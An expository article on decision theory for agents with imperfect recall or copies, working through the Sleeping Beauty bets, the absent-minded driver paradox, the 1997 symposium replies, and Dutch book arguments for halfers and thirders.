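# Choosing as a policy: decisions by agents who are copied, split or repeated

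## What does it mean to choose a policy for all instances of yourself?

In decision theory, a policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does, possibly at random, in each situation it can distinguish. Game theorists call this a strategy. A person who faces a choice only once can usually just ask which act is best, but the idea of a policy becomes useful when an agent faces the same choice on several occasions and can never tell which occasion it is. The agent's reasoning will then tend to produce the same act each time, and an act that looks good when taken once can be bad when taken every time. Game theorists and philosophers disagree about whether such an agent should pick the policy that is best over all the occasions and stick to it, or work out afresh on each occasion what is best from there.

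An instance of an agent is one occasion on which it decides. An agent can have several instances because of memory loss, copying or branching. With memory loss, a person wakes, decides, forgets, and wakes again to the same decision. With copying, someone duplicates the agent, and the original and the duplicate face the same choice in rooms that look alike. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that software is often in this position. People run the same program in many places, or test it in a simulation before they use it for real, and one run generally lacks the information that another run had.

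Branching is a less familiar case, in which a chance event such as a coin toss has several possible outcomes and the agent has a successor in each. On the ordinary view only one of these successors ever exists, while on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics they all do. Either way, each branch contains only one successor, whereas after memory loss or copying a single course of events can contain several instances whose gains and losses add up.

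### Sleeping Beauty and her bet

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) introduced to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that puts her back to sleep and makes her forget the waking. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she doesn't know what day it is or how the coin landed. How confident should she be that it landed heads?

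Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin was fair and Beauty knew she would wake, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many runs of the experiment about a third of all wakings follow heads. Elga defended 1/3. A few years earlier, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) had used a problem with the same structure, described a rule for forming beliefs that supports each answer, and declined to choose between them. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) describes a version without the drug, in which Beauty is in one of two labs and, on tails, someone makes a copy of her and puts it in the other.

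Suppose the researchers offer Beauty the same bet each time she wakes. She wins 12 if the coin landed heads and loses 10 if it landed tails.

A halfer who considers only the current bet expects 1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 10 = +1, and accepts. A thirder expects 1/3 × 12 − 2/3 × 10, which is about −2.67, and refuses. On Sunday, however, Beauty can evaluate the policy of accepting at every waking. On heads she makes one bet and wins 12. On tails she makes two and loses 20. The policy's expected value is therefore 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 20 = −4, while refusing every time is worth 0. By judging each bet separately, the halfer ends up following a policy she would have rejected on Sunday.

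The Sunday sum is an ex ante evaluation of a policy, based on its expected result before anyone tosses the coin, makes the copies or learns anything. The sums Beauty does on waking are de se (Latin for "about oneself") evaluations of an act, made from the position of one instance using that instance's beliefs about which instance it is.

The thirder's −2.67 also differs from −4, though both are losses and so count against the bet. The thirder has calculated the average loss per waking, while −4 is the average loss per experiment. The experiment contains 1.5 wakings on average, and 1.5 × −2.67 ≈ −4. The halfer's +1 cannot be converted to −4 this way, because multiplying it by any number of wakings still gives a gain.

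Piccione and Rubinstein had already described a bet of this kind, in which the agent wins 1.1 on the side of the coin with one visit and loses 1 per visit on the side with two. An agent with halfer beliefs takes it every time, and ends up with an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 2. (Such bets are relatives of the Dutch book, a set of individually acceptable bets that together guarantee a loss.)

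All these calculations treat the stakes as amounts of whatever Beauty values. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to doing this with money, because a bettor who maximises expected winnings will stake everything each time and eventually go broke. Abramowitz instead has Beauty maximise the long-run growth of her wealth. With bets at even odds, a thirder then stakes a third of her wealth on tails at each waking, whether she calculates this on Sunday or once she wakes on Monday.

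The two standpoints can also assign different values to an action and still give the same advice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, consider a decision point that the agent's plan reaches with only a tiny probability ε. Correcting a mistake there is worth 1 to an agent who has already arrived, but only ε to the same agent at the start. Both values are positive, so the agent should correct it either way. The halfer in the Sleeping Beauty problem gets conflicting advice because her two sums have opposite signs.

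### What Beauty cannot tell apart

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree that branches at each move by the agent or by chance. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. Beauty has one information set with three points: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. A policy must assign one act, or one lottery over acts, to the whole set. She cannot plan to accept on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, because she would not know which day it was.

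Beauty's difficulty comes from imperfect recall, which means that at a later decision point she lacks information she had at an earlier one. A card player who cannot see the other hands also has information sets with many points in them, but does not face this difficulty. In Piccione and Rubinstein's exact test for imperfect recall, each decision point has a list of the information sets the agent has passed through and the acts it took on the way. Recall is imperfect if two points in the same information set have different lists. Beauty's list for Tuesday includes her Monday waking and the answer she gave then, while her list for Monday includes neither.

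Her case also involves absentmindedness, meaning that a single course of events passes through the same information set more than once, as happens here with tails. The best-known example is a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

For an agent with perfect recall, a policy is best at the outset if and only if it still looks best whenever the agent checks it, so it doesn't matter whether the agent judges it on Sunday or on Monday. With imperfect recall, this equivalence can fail.

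### What an instance takes itself to be choosing

To decide what to do, Beauty needs both a probability for heads and a view about what her choice now implies for her choice at the other waking, if there is one.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed what its other instances do. Accepting on Monday does not cause Beauty to accept on Tuesday, so she counts one bet. The +1 and the −2.67 above both come from this causal calculation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, including news about its other instances. Accepting gives Beauty excellent evidence that she accepts at the other waking too, since she would have the same state of mind and reasons there. So on tails she should expect to lose 20.

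An evidential halfer computes 1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 20 = −4, which matches the ex ante figure, so she refuses the bet. Believing in 1/2 leads a halfer to accept the losing bet only if she also treats each bet separately.

An evidential thirder gets 1/3 × 12 − 2/3 × 20, or about −9.33. Her verdict is right, but she has counted the extra waking twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the doubled loss. In other games this double counting leads her to the wrong choice. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), choosing Left pays 5 on heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking on tails. Always playing Left is worth 2.5 ex ante, and always playing Right is worth 2. The evidential thirder calculates 5/3 for Left and 8/3 for Right, so she chooses Right.

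### Binding the later instances

Suppose Beauty can sign a contract on Sunday that voids any bet she accepts during the experiment. This is precommitment, which means binding one's later instances to an act before they face the choice. A causal halfer who foresees what she will do on waking should pay up to 4 for the contract, but a causal thirder should pay nothing, because she will refuse the bets anyway. Beauty could already refuse the bets without the contract, but signing it lets her decide on Sunday, when there is only one of her and she can add up the results of all her wakings.

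Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, have players choose their strategies before the game starts and remain committed to them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, require only that the agent would have wanted to commit to the policy at some earlier time, which may be hypothetical. It has to be hypothetical in one variant of Sleeping Beauty, where a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, because nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment.

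An agent may also have partial control over its later instances. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, object that the usual model does not specify whether the agent plans in advance or whether it can control its later instances. They imagine an officer in the field who can see the enemy and an artillery officer who cannot. The field officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to tell the artillery officer to open fire. Similarly, an agent might remember a decision but forget the reasons for it.

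### The forgetful agent as an organisation

The two officers resemble an interpretation the mathematician John Isbell gave in 1957. As Piccione and Rubinstein summarise it, the forgetful decision maker is an organisation whose members have the same interests and act on different occasions. Either the members cannot tell each other everything, or the organisation has to keep its orders simple. Each member receives an instruction, and the instructions together make up the policy.

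Beauty's bet can be restated as a problem for a firm with a Monday clerk and a Tuesday clerk. On heads, a customer offers the bet only to the Monday clerk; on tails, the customer offers it to both. The clerks work at identical desks with no calendar or telephone, so neither can tell which day it is or consult the other. Head office can give both clerks only one instruction, and it tells them to refuse because a rule of accepting would cost the firm 4 on average. Described this way, the case hardly seems puzzling, and the owners would object if a clerk accepted because he had calculated that this one bet was worth +1.

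Current work on teams uses much the same idea. In an example from *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin independently and win or lose together, and the paper treats them as a single player. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team as one "meta-player" with imperfect recall when its members know different things.

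The organisation also shows why a policy might include chance. Tewolde and colleagues imagine a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones, out of contact with its makers for a day, to find out what users like. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same thing and the makers learn very little. It is better to give every phone the same instruction to pick at random.

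Isbell's clerks work for one firm and follow a manual that someone at head office wrote, so they have a common goal and a single planner. But Sleeping Beauty's wakings have at most her Sunday self as a planner, and two copies of a person may each care about their own winnings rather than a common fund.

### Three claims

Someone who says that an agent should choose as a policy may mean any of the following:

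1. The policy with the best ex ante value is the one to precommit to.
2. Each instance should follow that policy even when nothing binds it.
3. An instance's own calculation, done correctly, already recommends following it.

The claim about precommitment is the least disputed. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best ex ante strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they immediately add that they have no firm view about how to resolve their paradox of the driver. Even the causal halfer accepts the claim, since she would buy the contract. But it gives no guidance to a Beauty who wakes up without a contract.

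Beauty must decide whether to follow the policy when nothing binds her to it. One argument for following it is that a good plan needs no second look unless the agent's information or preferences have changed, and Beauty always knew she would wake. An equally natural argument against is that one should do, at each moment, whatever is best given what one believes then. If Elga is right, Beauty's confidence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking, even though she has ruled out no possibility about the world, because her own place in time is now relevant to the question. This would weaken the first argument, since such a change in belief might justify changing the plan even without new information.

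Tewolde and colleagues suggest that de se evaluation may suit human beings who care about their current selves, while AI systems and teams should judge by the ex ante result. That standard seems right for Isbell's clerks, but it is harder to see why a copy with interests of its own should adopt it.

If an instance's own calculation already favours the best policy, the dispute about unbound instances mostly goes away, because following the policy no longer conflicts with that calculation. This is true of the causal thirder who refuses the 12/10 bet, and of the evidential halfer. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a general result for causal thirders, that no instance can expect to gain by departing from the best policy if all the others follow it. Cooper and colleagues say only that the best policy is "compatible" with this way of reasoning, because the same reasoning can also lead to a worse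 policy. Suppose an agent must choose left or right twice, forgetting the first choice before making the second, and gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and nothing for a mixture. If each instance expects the other to go right, both go right, but if each expects the other to go left, both go left, and neither has miscalculated.

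## Can the best plan look wrong when the time comes to carry it out?

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The motorway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and must sleep at a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and he is absentminded, so when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this while he is still in the bar.

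Suppose first that he has no coin or other random device, so he has only two policies to choose from. If his rule is to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0, and if his rule is to continue, he reaches the motel and gets 1. Neither rule takes him home, because he would have to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, and he cannot tell them apart. So he decides to continue, and sets off.

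Later he comes to an intersection. A driver who always continues passes both intersections on every trip, so he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each one. If he exits here, he expects 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. If he continues, he reaches the motel and gets 1, whichever intersection he is at. Exiting now looks twice as good as continuing, which was the plan he made in the bar.

Economists already knew that people abandon plans when their tastes change or they learn something. But the driver's tastes haven't changed, and he was always certain that he would reach an intersection. His new conclusion isn't stable either. If he is someone who exits, he would have exited at the first intersection, so this must be the first, and he should continue. But if he is someone who continues, this may well be the second, which is a reason to exit.

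### What a coin adds

The driver can do better if he carries a coin, or a set of coins with different biases. Let p be the probability that he continues each time he reaches an intersection, with a fresh toss each time. He exits at the first intersection with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². In the bar, the policy is therefore worth

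0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. So the best policy is to continue with probability 2/3 and otherwise exit, and his expected payoff is then 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Deciding by a fair coin would give him 1.25, which is still more than he gets at the motel.

Tossing a coin at each intersection can help the driver, even though he has no opponent to outguess, because it gives him some chance of continuing and then exiting. Neither "always exit" nor "always continue" can produce that sequence. If he instead tosses a single coin in the bar to choose between those two rules, he gains nothing, since his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1.

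John Isbell showed in 1957 that only an absentminded agent can gain by randomizing, and Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce the proof. If no course of events passes through an information set more than once, the agent's expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probabilities it uses there. A straight line has its highest point at an end, so some definite act does at least as well as any lottery. Repeating this argument for each information set replaces every lottery with a definite act. The driver, however, must continue twice to reach the motel, so his expected payoff has a p² term, and a curve can peak in the middle. Conversely, in any problem with absentmindedness, one can choose payoffs that make a random policy strictly best, by rewarding only an outcome that requires two different acts at the same information set.

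### The reversal

Randomising improves the plan, but the driver may still want to change it when he reaches an intersection. In nine typical trips under the best policy, he leaves at the first exit three times, reaches home twice and ends up at the motel four times. He visits the first intersection nine times and the second six times, so on reaching an intersection he should, as a thirder would, give probability 9/15 = 0.6 to its being the first.

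Piccione and Rubinstein now let him reconsider p, on the assumption that whatever he picks will apply here and at any later intersection. If he is at the first, a new p is worth 4p − 3p², just as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. He expects

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. The original 2/3 gives 1.6, so the driver would like to halve his chance of continuing.

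Making a habit of this would lower his payoff. A driver who switches to 1/3 whenever he reaches an intersection switches at the first one, so he drives the whole way with p = 1/3, and that policy is worth only 1. The figure of 1.8 depended on a 0.4 chance that he had already passed the first intersection under the old plan.

If he now adjusts his beliefs to fit p = 1/3, he gives the first intersection probability 0.75 and prefers p = 1/2. Adjusting again takes him to 5/12, and so on. To find where this settles, let α be the probability that he is at the first intersection. The best p for a given α satisfies 6αp = 7α − 3, and a driver who continues with probability p should have α = 1/(1 + p). Dividing the first equation by α and substituting gives 6p = 7 − 3(1 + p), so 9p = 4. The only plan he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9 and exit with probability 5/9. (Piccione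 and Rubinstein's reply to their critics once gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, which is a slip.) Judged from the bar, this plan is worth 4 × 4/9 − 3 × 16/81 = 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 from the plan he made there and would later want to revise.

The problem can arise even when the best policy involves no randomizing. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent may pass through one information set twice and then comes to another. Going left all three times yields 1, going left, right and then right yields 3, and every other sequence yields nothing. Always going left is the best policy, and no randomized policy does better. But at the first information set, the agent thinks it is equally likely to be on its first or second visit. Switching to right from here on then seems to be worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5.

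### Controlling one intersection or both

The reversal assumes that by choosing p at one intersection, the driver also settles what he will do at the next. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reject the charge of inconsistency, though they agree that he has different things to consider in the bar and on the road. They argue, as Piccione and Rubinstein quote them, that a driver at one intersection can determine his action only there. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other intersection, but he cannot change his action there from where he is. If he wants to coordinate the two actions, he has to do it before he leaves the bar.

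So take a driver who expects to follow the best plan at the other intersection, and let him vary only his present act:

- Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing from the first intersection leads to the second, where the plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing from the second leads to the motel. So continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

Neither act beats the other, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No probability of continuing other than two-thirds passes this test. If he expected to continue less often than that, continuing for certain would be better, and if he expected to continue more often, exiting for certain would be better. This is how a causal thirder reasons, and the driver's case is an instance of a general result that a best policy always passes this test.

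But this answer gives the driver no reason at the intersection to prefer the 2/3 coin to simply exiting, because if both acts are worth exactly 1.6, so is any lottery between them. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, asks how a driver who knows he ought to be indifferent can be so sure that he will use the 2/3 coin at the other intersection. Presumably he can be sure if he remembers choosing it in the bar and habitually keeps to plans he has no reason to break, but then his certainty depends largely on the plan. Schwarz also mistakenly claims in this draft that the test gives no answer if the first exit is worth 1 instead of 0. With those payoffs the two acts are equally good at p = 1/2, which is again the best policy.

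A more serious limitation appears when the driver has no coin to toss. If he expects to continue, exiting is better. If he expects to exit, he must be at the first intersection, where continuing is better. No definite act passes the test, although "continue" is clearly the better of his two policies. Aumann and his co-authors thought this version not particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the paradox in its strongest form. They argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, which need not include a randomising device. That seems right, so restricting the driver's control rescues the best policy only when he can randomise.

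For an evidential driver, choosing a coin in effect settles what he does at both intersections, as it did in the reversal. Schwarz points out that Piccione and Rubinstein wrongly held the 0.6 fixed while varying p. A driver who seriously considers p = 0 should be certain that he is at the first intersection. Once the belief changes along with p, the expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at about 1.67 when p is about 0.53. That p is neither the 2/3 chosen at the bar nor the stable 4/9. The evidential thirder has again counted the longer trips twice, as Beauty did. Without a coin, the evidential driver has no such difficulty. If he decided to exit, he could infer that he was at the first intersection and about to get 0, so he continues.

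### The symposium of 1997

*Games and Economic Behavior* published the driver's story together with a set of replies. Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the replies by whether the driver makes a plan before he sets out and whether he can control what he does at a later intersection. Most of the contributors recommended the 2/3 coin but disagreed about why.

Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* removes the planning stage and treats the driver as two separate agents. Chance decides which of them comes to the first intersection, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both agents must behave alike, the only equilibrium (a pair of policies where neither agent gains by changing only their own) is for each to continue with probability 2/3. Without that requirement, there is another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time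 the one who continues comes first and they get home, so this is worth 2 on average. The driver cannot do this because he cannot be a different agent at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would think about the drive in Gilboa's way, and they object that his language rules out by definition any control over one's later self.

Gilboa's version has the advantage that researchers can test it. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that standard experimental methods can't make a person absentminded or check whether someone is. They therefore had subjects play the game between two agents. When they repeatedly rematched the subjects at random, they found strong support for the equilibrium that matches the best plan made in the bar. Rematching probably matters because a fixed pair could learn to take different roles and earn 2. The result is evidence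 about how two people with a common interest coordinate, but it can't show what one forgetful person would or should do.

Battigalli keeps the planning stage and gives the driver slightly more control. An agent who reconsiders can change its present act and its acts at information sets that the original plan would never have reached. It cannot change its acts at information sets the plan does reach, because its later instance there cannot tell that anything has changed. The driver has only one information set, and his plan reaches it, so he controls only the present act and has no reason to abandon the 2/3 coin.

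The restriction matters more in a case without absentmindedness. An agent learns whether a chance event came out left or right, then chooses to stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the outcome and must answer "left" or "right". The best policy is to stop after left, and to go on and answer "right" after right. But an agent that has just learned the outcome was left would prefer to go on and answer "left", if it could remember this new answer after forgetting the outcome. Battigalli says that it can't. Piccione and Rubinstein reply with their example of a field officer, who could pass on an order without the facts behind it.

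Halpern limits the review to the first time the driver reaches an intersection. The driver then assumes he is at the first intersection, so α is 1 and his calculation is the same one he made in the bar. One justification is that if he wants to change the plan now, this must be his first opportunity, because otherwise he would have changed it earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein find this argument one-sided. If wanting to change the plan is evidence of where the driver is, being content with it should be evidence too, and a contented driver may well be at the second intersection. They are more sympathetic to another part of Halpern's paper, which proposes a richer model. Unlike the usual game tree, this model can state explicitly what an agent knows about the policy it is following.

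Lipman describes the opposite view of control, in which the driver assumes that the policy he picks now will also apply at any later intersection. On this view, the driver exits with probability 5/9. Lipman also objects to the idea that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation.

The replies all assume that the driver is in the same state of mind at both intersections. But a driver might recognise the first intersection on reaching it and, at the second, be unsure which one it was. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes the assumption that information sets divide the decision points into separate groups, and finds that the best plan can then fail the test of Aumann and his co-authors. An agent with more information can even do worse than one with less.

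### Why the trip seems worth more on the road

Suppose the driver keeps to his 2/3 coin throughout. He values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he is at an intersection, even though he was certain he would reach one. Grove and Halpern raised this puzzle in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*. As Piccione and Rubinstein report it, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while in the bar, but would refuse the same offer once he is on the road.

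The extra value comes from averaging over visits to intersections instead of over trips. Of the nine typical trips, two have a payoff of 4, four have a payoff of 1 and three have a payoff of 0, for a total of 12, or 4/3 per trip. Only trips that reach the second intersection have a positive payoff, so a driver who estimates his payoff at each intersection counts every successful trip twice and every failed trip once. The payoffs over all fifteen visits add up to 24, for an average of 24/15 = 1.6.

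*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) makes the same point with a passenger who doesn't choose the route. A car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, which the passenger cannot tell apart. At the start, the chance that the car passes both is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second, so the chance of passing both becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start but an expected gain of about $3.33 at an intersection.

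Buying one ticket at the start and buying one at every intersection are different purchases, so there is no inconsistency. A passenger who buys at every intersection ends up with two tickets whenever the car gets past the first, which is when tickets are most likely to pay. Judged from the start, that rule gains $5 on average. The passenger can therefore approve of it in advance and carry it out later, even though the ticket's value changes on the way.

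An offer to abandon the trip raises a harder problem than a side bet. Suppose that at each intersection someone offers the driver 1.5 to stop there. When he plans in the bar, a policy of accepting is worth 1.5, since he would accept at the first intersection, while refusing and using the 2/3 coin is worth 4/3. But at an intersection, a driver who expects always to refuse values going on at 1.6, so he refuses. A driver who expects always to accept knows that he must be at the first intersection. If he refused and tossed the coin, he would have a 2/3 chance of being offered 1.5 again. That chance is worth only 1, so he accepts. Both policies therefore pass when the driver checks one act at a time, though in the bar he prefers accepting. The rise from 4/3 to 1.6 is harmless only if nobody uses the higher number to choose between whole policies.

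Rabinowicz makes a similar distinction in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*. A change the driver fully expected leads him to evaluate his strategy differently, but it only seems to give him a reason to abandon it.

### The halfer's way out

All these calculations use thirder beliefs, which count visits. Schwarz argues that the paradox disappears for halfers. A halfer gives each kind of trip the same probability it had in the bar and divides that equally among the intersections on the trip. Under the 2/3 coin, a trip that ends at the first exit keeps its probability of 1/3, and the longer trips keep their 2/3, which splits into 1/3 for each intersection. The driver is at the first intersection with probability 2/3, instead of the thirder's 0.6.

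Since the probabilities of the three destinations haven't changed, the trip is still worth 4/3, and there is no rise in value to explain. For any coin, if the driver's choice covers both intersections, its value is 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, so 2/3 is again the best choice.

Suppose someone tells the halfer that he is at the first intersection, about to toss a coin that will send him on with probability 2/3. Before that, he gave probability 1/3 to each of the two remaining possibilities, going on and exiting, so he must now give each of them 1/2, even though he knows the coin's bias. Schwarz accepts this as part of the halfer position, but others may take it as a reason to reject it.

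The rescue also depends on letting the driver's choice here carry over to the other intersection. If the halfer follows Aumann and his co-authors and holds the other intersection fixed at the 2/3 coin, exiting is worth 1/3 × 4, or about 1.33, and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1, or about 1.67, so he would abandon the best plan and continue for certain. On Schwarz's figures, no coin is stable for such a driver. If he expects to continue with a probability below about 0.74, he should continue for certain. Above that threshold he should exit for certain, and at the threshold either certain choice is better than any coin. Schwarz suggests that even a causal reasoner should let his expected choice change with his actual one, since a view about what one does at "any intersection" includes this one, but the draft only sketches this suggestion.

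Halfer beliefs alone don't help either when the driver has no coin. If he plans to continue, halfers and thirders both give each intersection probability 1/2, and a single exit still looks worth 2. The draft's subtitle, "no paradox for halfers", therefore applies only to evidential halfers. The best policy still looks best to them when the time comes to act, and also to causal thirders if they have a coin. Causal halfers and evidential thirders can be led to abandon it.

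Spohn (2025), in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, attributes the puzzle to alternatives that the driver can pick out only as "this intersection" and cannot otherwise tell apart. Spohn identifies a common assumption about how beliefs about such alternatives relate to beliefs about the world, restates it as a general principle of symmetry, and shows that the usual solution follows from it.

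### Is any reading forced?

After all the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein said that they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox. They weren't surprised that it disappears under specific assumptions about control and planning, but they objected that nothing in the description of the drive requires those assumptions. Aumann and his co-authors had dismissed control over the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what process leads a driver to treat a change of act at the current intersection as a one-off, rather than as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

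They also offered a version in which the driver has real control over what comes next. At each intersection he runs a program that works out the rational policy for the drive, then prompts him for Y or N. If he types Y, the program carries out its answer. If he types N, it erases itself and leaves behind a program that continues with some stated probability from then on, without asking again. Even a rational driver with a rational program can have reason to type N. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, the stated alternative is 1/3, and the driver assumes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. By the earlier calculation, typing Y is worth 1.6 and typing N is worth 1.8. He would type Y against every alternative only if the program recommended exiting with probability 5/9, and Piccione and Rubinstein add that this plan would fail other tests.

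The prompt changes the problem, though, because N is a crude form of memory that lets the driver behave differently at the second intersection than at the first. Judged from the bar, always typing Y is worth 4/3 and always typing N is worth 1. If he types Y with probability q, the policy is worth 1 + q − 2q²/3, which peaks at 1.375 when q = 3/4. A driver who knew about the prompt in advance and could randomize his answer would therefore plan to type N a quarter of the time. When he reached an intersection under that plan, typing Y and typing N would both be worth 5/3, so he would have no reason to change his mind.

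## What do bets show about how a repeated bettor should choose?

A halfer who accepts the 12/10 bet at every waking loses 4 on average, but she wins whenever the coin lands heads. If a bookmaker also sells her a suitable bet on Sunday, she can lose whichever way the coin lands. *Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) uses a pair of bets like this to argue that Beauty's confidence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

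### Hitchcock's two bets

On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet on tails. At each waking he sells her a bet on heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Waking bet | +10 | −10 on Monday, −10 on Tuesday |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

He adds a small sweetener to each bet, so that someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely expects a slight gain. On Sunday halfers and thirders both think this, so Beauty buys the first bet. A halfer still thinks so when she wakes, and if she considers only the bet in front of her, she buys the second bet too. She then loses a little under 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A thirder, on waking, values the second bet at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.33, and turns it down.

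A Dutch book counts against someone's beliefs only if she knows which bets are coming. Otherwise a bookmaker could exploit anybody, for example by selling bets on rain only when the day will be dry. Hitchcock's bookmaker therefore sleeps and wakes when Beauty does, with the same memory loss. He never knows more about the day than she does, so he has to offer the same bet every time.

*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) rejects Halpern's proposed Dutch book against thirders because it breaks this rule. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. If the bookmaker offers the waking bet only on Monday, Beauty can infer from the offer that it is Monday. She then gives heads probability 1/2 and refuses the bet. If he offers it at every waking, she wins 10 twice on tails and comes out 5 ahead overall. He can guarantee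 her a loss only by misleading her about when he will make the offer.

### Where the second waking gets counted

Hitchcock's Dutch book depends on how the halfer makes decisions as well as on her beliefs. An evidential halfer counts both bets on tails, as she did with the 12/10 bet, so she values accepting at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and refuses. (Briggs prints −10, but Briggs's formula yields −5.) Frank Arntzenius made this point in 2002, before Hitchcock published.

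Briggs constructs a different Dutch book against evidential thirders. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. The waking bet, offered at each waking, loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. An evidential thirder treats accepting once as evidence that she accepts at every waking, so she counts the tails win as 10. She values accepting at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, and accepts if a small sweetener is added. On heads she wins 15 and loses 20, and on tails she loses 15 and wins 5 twice, so she loses about 5 either way. As before, she has counted the extra waking twice, once in the 2/3 and once in the 10.

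The pattern is easier to see with a general bet that pays *h* on heads and *t* at each waking on tails. Judged on Sunday, always accepting is worth (*h* + 2*t*)/2, so it is a good policy when *h* + 2*t* is positive. The four kinds of bettor use these tests:

| | Accepts when | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | *h* + *t* > 0 | accepts | refuses |
| Causal thirder | *h* + 2*t* > 0 | refuses | refuses |
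| Evidential halfer | *h* + 2*t* > 0 | refuses | refuses |
| Evidential thirder | *h* + 4*t* > 0 | refuses | accepts |

The causal thirder counts the second waking in her beliefs, and the evidential halfer counts it in the stakes. Both include it once when calculating a bet's expected value, as they would on Sunday, while the causal halfer leaves it out.

Briggs proves that both of the middle pairings are safe from every Dutch book of this kind. The proof compares Beauty with an imaginary bettor who bets only once in each possible course of events, with stakes multiplied by the number of wakings. The two accept corresponding bets, and Briggs shows that a Dutch book against Beauty would yield one against the imaginary bettor. Paul Teller had already proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against someone who bets only once and updates her beliefs in the standard way.

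The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at all wakings she cannot tell apart, that her accepting a bet is not evidence about the coin, and that betting has no side effects. It also treats her choice as evidence only about wakings where she has exactly the same information. Vincent Conitzer later dropped this last restriction and constructed a Dutch book against evidential bettors, both halfers and thirders.

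### Can it be rational to accept a sure loss?

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz 2008) defends the causal halfer and compares her position to a two-player game. Each player has a closed box, and a fair coin decides whether both boxes contain 60 or both are empty. A player who opens a full box keeps the money, but opening an empty one costs each player 40.

Opening your box improves your expected result by 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 40 = 10, whatever the other player does. But if both players open their boxes, each expects to lose 10, while if both leave them shut, neither loses anything, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other player is your clone, you can be confident that the clone will do whatever you do. An evidential reasoner therefore leaves the box shut, while a causal reasoner still opens it.

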